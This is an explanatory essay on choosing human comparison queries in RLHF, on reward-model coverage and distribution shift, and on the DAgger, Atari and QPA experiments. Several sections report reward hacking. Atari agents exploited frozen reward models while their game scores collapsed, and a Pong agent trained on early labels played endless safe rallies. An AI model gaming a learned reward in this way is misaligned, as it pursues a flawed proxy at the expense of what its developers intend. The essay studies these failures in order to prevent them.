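# Choosing which questions to ask human raters as an AI system's behaviour changes, and how data coverage limits a learned reward model

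## How a system learns from human comparisons, and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. Developers use it where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a simulated robot's backflip or a helpful reply to a question. Raters compare examples of the system's behaviour, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which example they would pick. Developers then train the system to get high scores from the reward model, because people could not judge all the millions of things it tries in training.

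In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach agents Atari games and simulated robot tasks, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did. Language-model developers later adopted the method. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that doing it well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

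A reward model is reliable on behaviour similar to what people have rated, but training changes the system's behaviour. Comparisons that were informative at the start may, a few weeks later, cover behaviour the system no longer shows. Someone has to keep choosing which comparisons to collect next, and researchers call the rule for choosing them query selection.

### The training loop

The system in training is the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability in each situation. For a chatbot the situation is the user's prompt and the response is the whole reply. One turn of the loop goes like this:

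1. The policy produces behaviour, such as stretches of play in a game or several replies to one prompt.
2. Raters see two samples side by side and pick the better.
3. Developers fit the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that behaviour with higher scores becomes more probable.
5. The policy now behaves differently, and any further samples come from the changed policy.

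In the 2017 experiments, all of these steps ran at once, and raters received clips of one or two seconds while the agent was still training. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model developers more often run the steps one after another, so the policy changes for longer while the reward model stays the same.

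A reward model differs from an ordinary predictor, such as one that estimates house prices from floor area, in that it influences what it must score next. As the policy is trained, it shifts towards outputs that get high scores, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score $r_A$ and behaviour B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

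$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when they differ by 3.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the 73% prediction, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first behaviour and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, so the predicted probability of a preference never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

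The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that such differences are all that can be learned from comparisons. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reply is good. Lambert notes that in practice the chosen reply is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

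Strictly, a value model predicts how much reward the current policy will receive on average from a given situation onwards, although some writers use the term for a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines this value as the policy's average reward on a prompt. Many training algorithms use a value model alongside the reward model to steady the updates. The value model learns from the reward model's scores and involves no raters, so improving it teaches the developers nothing more about people's judgments.

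### Coverage

Coverage is how well the rated behaviours represent those on which the reward model will be used. Suppose a reward model errs on 5% of comparisons of familiar behaviour and on 40% of comparisons of a new kind, where it does little better than a coin. The new kind makes up 1% of the data. The average error is then

$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 5.35\%$$

and a developer who tests the model on held-back comparisons from the same data will be satisfied with it. In a test set of 1,000 comparisons, only ten concern the new kind, and about four of those come out wrong.

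Training now carries the policy to a point where it shows the new kind half the time. On the policy's own behaviour the error is

$$0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 22.5\%$$

though the model has not changed. Statisticians speak of distribution shift when the cases to which people apply a model differ from the cases on which they trained it.

Training pushes the policy towards the new kind of response. Liu and colleagues stress that average error over the rated comparisons is the wrong measure, because training favours the responses with the highest scores, which include those the reward model overrates. Casper and colleagues write that the reward model is inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". The result is *overoptimisation*, in which further training keeps raising the score while true quality falls.

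Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated this in a small example. The policy chose points on a plane, a known formula stood in for human judgment, and the reward model was a neural network with four hidden units. They measured the reward model's accuracy on pairs of points drawn from the current policy. Accuracy started high and fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward improved for a while and then got worse.

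More comparisons of the starting policy's behaviour may not fix the problem. The same paper contains a proof that a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of this kind can still be the wrong one for a later policy. The proof assumes that the reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgment exactly. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and fitting puts them where the data are sparse. If the reward model could match human judgment exactly, and every response appeared in the data at least occasionally, enough of these comparisons would solve the problem. Neither condition looks realistic for language models, and the number of comparisons needed could be enormous.

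Human raters cannot rate every possible response in advance. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the standard methods need comparisons spread evenly over all prompts and responses to reach the best policy, and that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible responses ten fragments long. In practice, the data need to cover the behaviour that the policy will actually show. Theorists express this coverage as a coverage coefficient, a bound on how far the policy's probabilities may exceed those in the data.

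*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case in which a learned reward stayed accurate despite distribution shift. The experiments followed Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, through training and compared the reward with the actual correctness of 25,600 of the model's own answers per run. The gap between the two stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the true share of correct answers. However, the questions had an answer key, and the reward only estimated whether an answer was correct, which is a narrower task than predicting what people will like. The method of checking is still worth copying, because it tested the reward on the model's answers as the model changed rather than on a fixed benchmark.

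### The KL penalty

Instead of extending the data to wherever the policy goes, a developer can hold the policy near the data. The standard tool is the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a training cost that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. The reference is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

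$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. To compute $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, one takes the responses that the policy produces, divides the policy's probability for each by the reference policy's, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Identical policies give zero.

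If a reference policy produces some new kind of response 1% of the time and the trained policy produces it half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. Ackermann and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their language-model experiments. At that value, the penalty for this change is only 0.08 points of score.

One can also calculate how large an error in the reward model would be enough to cause such a move. As Liu and colleagues set out, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Moving the new kind of response from odds of 1 to 99 to even odds takes a factor of 99, which requires a score advantage of $\beta \ln 99$, or about 4.6 times $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$ that is 0.23 points, a gap at which Bradley-Terry predicts that raters would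 split about 56 to 44. Overrating the new kind by 0.23 points would therefore be enough to make it half of the policy's responses if training reached the optimum, though real training usually stops short of that. At $\beta = 1$ the error would have to be 4.6 points.

A stronger penalty gives more protection against new behaviour that the reward model overrates, but it equally discourages new behaviour that people would like better. Telling the two apart requires further human judgments.

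### Two things called "online"

Researchers use "online" both for training in which an old reward model scores new behaviour and for training in which people judge new behaviour. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and counts scoring by a fixed reward model as online. Xiong and colleagues reserve the word for methods that go back to the raters during training. They use "offline" for the common recipe in which PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, optimises the policy against a fixed reward model.

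In the earlier example, the old reward model could score a million new responses and its error on them would still be 22.5%, because scoring produces no information about what people think. If raters judge 1,000 comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, about 500 of them concern the new kind of behaviour, compared with ten in the original thousand. *Fresh labels* is the safer term for these new judgments. *Offline data* are comparisons that developers collect once, before training, and never add to.

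*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) recommended dealing with distribution shift by continuing to sample from the current policy, asking people to label the new samples, and retraining the reward model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the simplest form of this procedure. In each round, the current policy produces two responses to a prompt, a rater (or a larger language model standing in for one) picks the better one, and developers train the next policy on all the comparisons collected so far. Updating a large model after every answer would be wasteful, so developers usually collect a big batch of comparisons per round, a variant that *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls iterative RLHF.

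Behaviour is "on-policy" if the current version of the policy produced it. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data also use the term loosely for output from the same family of models, and adds that the need for on-policy comparisons is widely assumed but "not well documented".

Casper and colleagues warn that refreshing human labels too often wastes information in the answers already collected, while waiting too long lets the policy drift into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Christiano and colleagues found an extreme case in the game Pong, where an agent whose reward model was trained only on early play could learn to avoid losing points but not to score them.

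### Ensemble disagreement

Researchers who collect fresh labels on a system's current behaviour must still choose which pairs to show raters. One widely used guide is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of predictions among several reward models trained on the same data. Christiano and colleagues gave each model its own random resample of the comparisons. They then drew many candidate pairs, had every model predict the rater's choice, and sent raters the pairs with the highest variance across predictions.

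Suppose three models each predict a probability of 0.5 that the rater will pick the first clip. The variance is 0, because all three predict a toss-up. On another pair they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is again 0.5, but the variance is 0.107, and whichever clip the rater picks, the answer will be evidence against one of the models. A rule that chose the pairs with an average prediction closest to 0.5 would treat these two pairs alike, and could use up its questions on toss-ups.

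*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gave this idea its standard mathematical form. Its score is the total uncertainty about the answer minus the noise that would remain even if one knew the right model. For the toss-up, both are 1 bit, so there is nothing to learn. For the predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the noise, averaged over the three models, is 0.65 bits, so one answer should yield 0.35 bits.

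The models can agree and still be wrong. If all three predict 0.9 for a pair that raters would decide the other way, the variance is 0 and the rule skips the pair. This can easily happen where the shared data have a gap. Christiano and colleagues called their variance rule a "crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

The score of Houlsby and colleagues also does not target coverage. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that it rewards learning about the model's parameters and ignores which inputs people will need predictions for. In the example with the 22.5% error, the reward model most urgently needs to improve on the new half of the policy's behaviour, but a disagreement score gives a pair no extra weight for belonging to that half.

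## Atari games, 2017 and 2018: reward models trained only on early behaviour

Robotics researchers had already met this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the program learns from recordings of the expert to predict what the expert would do in each situation. The recordings contain only situations the expert got into, so a program that performs slightly worse soon gets into situations where it hasn't been shown what to do.

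### How copying errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the cost and proposed a remedy. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and the task lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case a single wrong action takes the clone somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every remaining step wrong too. A slip at the first step then spoils $T$ steps, a slip at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is roughly $\varepsilon(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, or about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. The formal bound is

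$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost of the task (each step costs between 0 and 1), $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ the clone. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost on a 100-step task. On a 1,000-step task it allows 1,000, which is failure at every step.

The remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

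1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. The expert gives the right action for each situation that the learner reached.
4. Developers add these answers to all the earlier ones and train the learner again on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best on validation data.

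For this procedure Ross and colleagues proved a bound that grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations that the successive learners reached over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but if a mistake can be fatal, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage over cloning disappears. The proof also requires enough rounds and a training method whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy.

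The paper tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

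In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its recordings contained no examples of being stuck. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but the expert then supplied the actions that would get them out. Mario went slightly further when the expert also took some of the actions in early rounds, covering 3,030 units of distance per stage instead of 2,980. This probably helped because the early learners otherwise filled the dataset with repetitive examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

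Later theory has narrowed the case for going back to the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can also achieve linear growth if the learner minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses one policy for all time steps. Without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can do better.

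Real learners often cannot match the expert exactly, which revives the concern that cloning's errors grow quickly with task length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments with learners that saw less of the situation than their expert did, on tasks of 50 to 450 steps. Cloning got markedly worse as tasks got longer, and DAgger less so. The paper suggests that the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy matters more than a shortage of data. Ackermann and colleagues' proof about reward models depends on this same condition. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives examples in which a clone's errors grow exponentially with task length, even in stable physical systems. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) extends the exponential result to experts who make random errors, and finds much slower growth for learners that can query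 the expert during training. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to agents built on language models.

### What the 2017 experiments asked people

DAgger needs an expert who can do the task and is willing to label every situation the learner reaches. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people could recognise but not demonstrate. They could collect human judgments on only a tiny share of that behaviour, so they had to choose which parts to ask about.

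The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For the Atari games, their instructions were to play the game for five minutes, then watch pairs of clips and pick the one in which "better things happen". They could also answer "tie", which counted as an even split, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. Each answer took three to five seconds. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

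The reward model scored each moment of play from the last four frames, and a clip's score was the sum of its moments' scores. The team blanked out the on-screen score so that the model could not read it. For comparison, they ran experiments in which a program answered the questions from the game's true score, producing synthetic labels with no human error.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers did nearly as well as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 human answers each. With synthetic labels, BeamRider and Pong came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, while Breakout and Space Invaders improved a great deal but did not match it. Human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. One suspected cause of this gap was poor coverage, because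 contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the game.

The schedule put most of the questions early without stopping them later. In Atari, 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy that acted at random. After that, the labelling rate after $T$ frames was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

so it had halved after 5 million frames and was down to a tenth after 45 million. The team wanted a good reward model from the start, but also one that could adapt as the agent reached new parts of the game. In Atari they trained it on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new answers would carry enough weight. By the end of a 5,500-label run, all the comparisons of the untrained policy had dropped out.

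### Pong with early questions only

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or changing them one at a time and retraining with synthetic labels. They averaged the results over five runs per robot task and three per Atari game. With single frames instead of clips, reaching the same result would have taken many more comparisons. Training the reward model on exact numerical scores instead of comparisons gave much worse results on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in Atari.

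The change most relevant to coverage was to ask all the questions at the start of training, so the reward model had to score all of the agent's later behaviour after learning only from its earliest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues report that this performed poorly and could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, playing extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over.

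The early-only Atari runs had 5,000 labels, compared with 5,500 in the normal runs, and every label was correct according to the game's score. Too few labels or careless raters therefore can't explain the failure. The remaining explanation is that the questions covered only early behaviour.

According to the paper, the situations the agent encountered changed during training, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The paper does not break down the Pong data, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. An untrained player loses nearly every point. If one clip in ten shows the agent losing a point and one in a thousand shows it winning one, then 5,000 comparisons, or 10,000 clips, would contain about 1,000 lost points and ten won points. The reward model would get plenty of evidence that letting the ball past is bad, but almost none that getting it past the opponent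 is good.

Early in training the gap does no harm, because an agent that misses every ball should first learn to hit it. Once the agent can return every ball, though, it gains nothing by winning, because the reward model scores a clip of a winning shot about the same as a clip of an ordinary rally. An ambitious shot may also lose the point, so returning the ball safely forever is close to the best policy under the learned reward. That policy's true score is zero, which is better than losing every point but far short of winning.

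If raters were asked questions throughout training, they would start to see clips of competent play. Some clips would show the agent winning a point and others an uneventful exchange, and a few comparisons between the two would supply what the early data lacked. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning.

### Demonstrations and frozen reward models in 2018

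Asking raters questions throughout training helps only if the agent does something worth asking about. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must get through a long series of rooms and traps before much happens, so an agent that explores at random produces many pairs of clips in which it achieves nothing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by starting with demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent learned to imitate them before anyone compared clips, so the first comparisons were of behaviour that already resembled competent play.

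During reinforcement learning, the agent kept the demonstrations permanently in its memory of past play, and an extra training term pushed it to value the expert's action above the alternatives. In some runs, the program also paired each clip from the initial questions with a random clip of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's as better. This produced 1,000 additional comparisons from 500 questions. These automatic labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had not found the winning trick of tunnelling behind the wall.

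The full schedule had 6,800 labels. The first 500 came at the start, and the rest came at a rate that fell by the same formula as in 2017, which puts about 1,800 of the remaining 6,300 in the first tenth of training and about 250 in the last tenth. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels. Synthetic labels arrived after every 100,000 steps of play, and human labels about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. The reward model stayed fixed between batches of labels, so this "online" method worked in rounds. Unlike the 2017 Atari runs, the method kept all earlier labels.

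To test what would happen without further questions, the team then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, it did not score significantly better than the original agent in any game, and it did much worse in three.

| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations | New agent with a frozen reward model |
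|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | Not significant | No significant gain |
| Breakout | Not significant | No significant gain |
| Enduro | Harmful: the expert played rather poorly | No significant gain |
| Hero | Large benefit; without them, more labels did not help | Much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress without them | Much worse |
| Pong | Not significant | No significant gain |
| Private Eye | No progress without them | Much worse |
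| Q*bert | Large benefit, even with the fewest labels | No significant gain |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful | No significant gain |

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues link such loopholes to the fact that their reward models matched the true score well over long stretches of play but less well over a second or two. For example, if a model gives some credit for the moments just before the agent picks up a treasure, an agent can collect that credit repeatedly without picking up the treasure.

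Unlike the reward model in Pong, these frozen reward models had learned from a whole training run, including the successful play at the end. But their comparisons covered only one agent's behaviour. A second agent, starting afresh, could try things that the first had never tried and that nobody had rated. A reward model that works for the policy it was trained alongside may therefore fail for another, no matter how many labels it learned from.

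When raters kept answering questions during training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the predicted reward rise temporarily while the game score fell, especially when labels were noisy. They saw agents persistently exploit the reward model only when it was frozen. Otherwise, once an agent used a loophole often enough, clips of it reached the raters, who could rate it lower.

That correction depends on what the raters reward. The human labellers in the 2018 Pong and Breakout runs cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't reduce the game's score, and the agent became passive. Although these labels were fresh, more of the same kind would have reinforced the error.

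No agent in either paper had a KL penalty or anything else that held it near a fixed reference policy. The 2017 agents got a small bonus for keeping their actions random, which encourages exploration. On the robot tasks, the training algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy, but not the total change over many updates. The 2018 demonstration term applied only to situations in the expert's recordings. After language-model developers adopted a KL penalty, people disagreed about whether it removes the problem.

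### Disagreement against random choice

Both papers also tested ways of choosing which pairs of clips to ask about. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed from the agent's latest play, then chose those on which three reward models disagreed most. One of their ablations isolated the effect of this selection rule by keeping the three models but picking pairs at random. Random selection did better on some tasks.

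Ibarz and colleagues tried the same kind of selection a year later and found that it did not improve on random choice. Running several reward models also slowed the updates, so they went back to a single model and random clips for all nine games. They also tried to widen coverage by hand, asking for comparisons between two clips of the expert's play, but this did not change performance.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement also failed to beat random choice on text. The paper gives a likely cause, which is that how much the models disagreed on a prediction was only weakly related to its actual error. Their average prediction was still well calibrated, meaning that when it gave one answer a 70% chance, raters chose that answer about 70% of the time.

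The Atari ensembles also computed variance from only three predictions, which gives a rough estimate. Random selection was a stronger baseline than it sounds, because in both Atari papers it drew on the agent's recent play. Its questions therefore followed the agent into new parts of the game, whether or not the reward models' disagreement reflected the change. Selection by disagreement started from the same recent clips and then favoured the unusual ones. Experiments on a navigation task in 2023 suggested that informative questions can also fail to help because they concern behaviour the system no longer shows.

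## A navigation task, 2023: questions about behaviour the system no longer shows

In both Atari papers, raters compared clips of the agent's recent play. The 2017 training algorithms learned only from the current policy's behaviour, then discarded the data. Robotics researchers soon turned to algorithms that need less new data because they store the agent's past experience and keep learning from it. The researchers also drew their questions for raters from this store, called the replay buffer, and much of it shows how the agent behaved under earlier policies.

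Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that carefully chosen questions often do little better than random ones because of query-policy misalignment, a mismatch between the questions and the agent's current behaviour. An answer can improve the reward model's predictions about behaviour the agent no longer shows but do little for the next round of training.

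### How PEBBLE reuses old experience

The experiments started from PEBBLE, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed to get more out of each human answer. At first the agent explores without human input. Its reward for reaching a situation is the logarithm of the distance to one of the nearest stored situations, so it earns most by going where it has rarely been. The first questions are therefore about varied movements instead of random twitching.

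Once people start comparing clips, the program rescores the entire store each time the reward model changes. Otherwise the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards.

Lee and colleagues also defined the ideal question as the one whose answer would most improve the agent after further training. Finding it would require predicting everything the retrained agent might do, so they considered three rules that take less computation: choosing pairs of clips at random, choosing pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most, and choosing pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50. None of these rules depends on whether the agent still behaves as it does in the clips.

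### Eight questions about crossing a square

In the navigation task, an agent starts at (1, 1) and should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving up to one unit along each axis per step. The direct route takes nine diagonal steps. The paper's main text describes a square ten units on a side, but its appendix extends the area to −10 on both axes. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A script used this reward to answer eight questions, each about a pair of five-step clips.

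Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE with three rules for selecting clips. The first question was random in every run. After that, one version chose clips at random from the store, another chose those on which the reward models disagreed most, and the third chose recently collected clips. The team then plotted the chosen clips against the area the policy was visiting at the time. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay outside that area. PEBBLE learned much better with recent clips than with either of the other rules.

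Eight comparisons cover only 80 steps of behaviour, so each one matters. Suppose the agent already heads roughly towards the goal but drifts to one side. If the script compares two clips from a far corner, left over from early exploration, its answer shows which part of that corner is better but not how bad the drift is. Comparing a recent clip that drifts with one that doesn't provides that information. The reward model trained on recent clips did not match the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly.

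Choosing questions by disagreement may even make the mismatch worse. Reward models trained on only a few comparisons are likely to disagree most about unfamiliar situations, and a large store contains many places that the agent visited once and left.

But misalignment cannot explain every failure of disagreement-based selection. Hu and colleagues note that the problem does not arise when the agent learns only from its current behaviour, because the questions then come from that behaviour too. The 2017 Atari agents learned this way, and random selection still beat disagreement on some tasks.

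### Asking only about the latest trajectories

The proposed remedy, QPA (short for query-policy alignment), takes about 20 lines of code on top of PEBBLE:

1. The program keeps a second, small buffer containing only the most recent trajectories, or complete attempts at the task. For most tasks it holds ten, and each new trajectory pushes out the oldest.
2. At each round of questions, the program draws random pairs of 50-step clips from this buffer and puts them to the rater.
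3. From each labelled pair it cuts 20 shorter pairs, 35 to 45 steps long, and gives each the same answer as the original.
4. It trains a single reward model on these pairs and rescores all stored experience.
5. It trains the agent on batches of 1,024 steps, half from the small buffer and half from the full store. Once the questions stop, every batch comes from the full store.

Step 3 assumes that parts of the better clip are also better. This can fail, for instance if a runner stumbles at the start and then recovers, but each cut keeps at least 70% of the original clip. The cuts help the reward model learn more from each answer without adding human judgments.

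Step 5 matters because the agent learns from the reward model's scores indirectly, through a value model that it trains to estimate the long-run reward of each action. If that training used mostly old experience, the value model could remain inaccurate about current behaviour even where the reward model had just improved.

### The error bound

The paper's appendix supports this reasoning with a short proof. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of situations and actions that the current policy $\pi$ produces. On that distribution, let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error, and let $\alpha$ be the average error the value model makes in estimating long-run reward as the reward model scores it. Then

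$$\| Q^\pi_r - \hat{Q}^\pi_{\hat r} \|_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The left side is the average gap between the true long-run value of the policy's actions and the estimate that training uses. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. An average error of $\epsilon$ per step contributes $\epsilon$ at the current step, $\gamma\epsilon$ at the next, $\gamma^2\epsilon$ at the one after that, and so on, for a total of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, which multiplies the reward error by 100. An average error of 0.02 per step can shift the long-run estimate by 2.

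The formula does not include errors about behaviour outside $d^\pi$, so Hu and colleagues would use the questions on behaviour inside it. They present the bound as an aid to intuition. The summation in its derivation assumes that the situations one step later have the same distribution as the current ones. This is roughly true for a steady walk, but not for a trip from one corner of a square to another.

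The bound also covers only the actions the policy takes. To improve, the agent has to compare those actions with alternatives, which the reward model may judge badly wrong. Accuracy on current behaviour is enough to evaluate the current policy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a better one.

### Nine simulated tasks

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies walk, run or stand, and three in which a robot arm opens a drawer, opens a door or unlocks a door. They compared it with PEBBLE and SURF (2022), which builds on PEBBLE by adding comparisons that no rater has judged. If the reward model is confident enough about which clip in a pair a rater would prefer (above 99% in most of these tests), SURF uses the prediction as the answer. It also crops clips to get more training examples.

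On each task, all three methods got the same number of answers at the same intervals. PEBBLE and SURF chose questions by disagreement among three reward models. The table gives final results averaged over five runs, as scores out of 1,000 for locomotion and success rates for the robot arm. The last column gives the results of an agent that learned from the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
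|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
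| Open door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the best average of the three methods on every task, and on some it needed far fewer labels. On the walking task it scored 672 with 60 labels, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. The robot-arm results are much weaker evidence. On the drawer task, the standard deviation was over 40 percentage points for each method, so a seven-point lead means little. SURF's automatically generated labels raised the average above PEBBLE's on only three of the nine tasks.

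The number of labels still mattered when the questions were well chosen. With 5,000 labels instead of 10,000, QPA's score on the humanoid task fell from 467 to 79, and PEBBLE's fell from 385 to 28.

Results also depended on when the questions stopped. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the script answered ten questions every 20,000 steps, so a budget of 100 ran out after about 200,000 steps. On the quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than the agent with the true reward, then stalled after the questions ended. In further runs where the script kept answering throughout training, QPA often learned faster than that agent, and it reached higher scores on the quadruped running task. Like the Pong agent trained on early answers, QPA seems to have needed new judgments as its behaviour improved.

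### Which change made the difference

QPA differs from PEBBLE in its choice of questions, training batches and extra cuts, so we can't tell from the table which change helped. Hu and colleagues therefore added only the small question buffer to PEBBLE on three tasks. Scores rose substantially, and the current policy gave a much higher probability to the actions in the chosen clips. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the questions' relevance to current behaviour matters.

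In other tests, QPA did worse when none of the training batch came from recent experience, but raising that share from 50% to 80% made little difference. The shorter cuts helped on most tasks but not all.

The buffer must be small enough that its trajectories reflect the current policy, but large enough that its clips differ in useful ways. On the quadruped running task, a buffer of 50 trajectories brought no improvement. A buffer of five was not always better than a buffer of ten, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the clips in the smaller buffer were too similar. For the robot arm they used larger buffers, of 30 or 60. *Active Reward Modeling*, a study of reward models for language models, likewise recommends comparing responses whose rewards differ moderately, while also exploring a wide range of responses.

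The paper's settings list a question buffer of size 100 for PEBBLE, so the comparison on these tasks may have been between a short window of experience and a longer one, rather than between recent experience and the agent's whole history. If so, experience can lose its relevance quite quickly.

In all these tests, a script answered the questions without error by adding up the true reward in each clip. This probably favours a small buffer, because a script can separate two nearly identical clips that a person could not rank. In one small test, two people from the research team gave 100 answers on the cheetah task and could skip questions they found too hard. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The agent trained on human answers also moved more naturally than the one trained on the script's answers, because the script counted only forward speed and so ranked a cheetah moving forward while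 lying down above one standing still.

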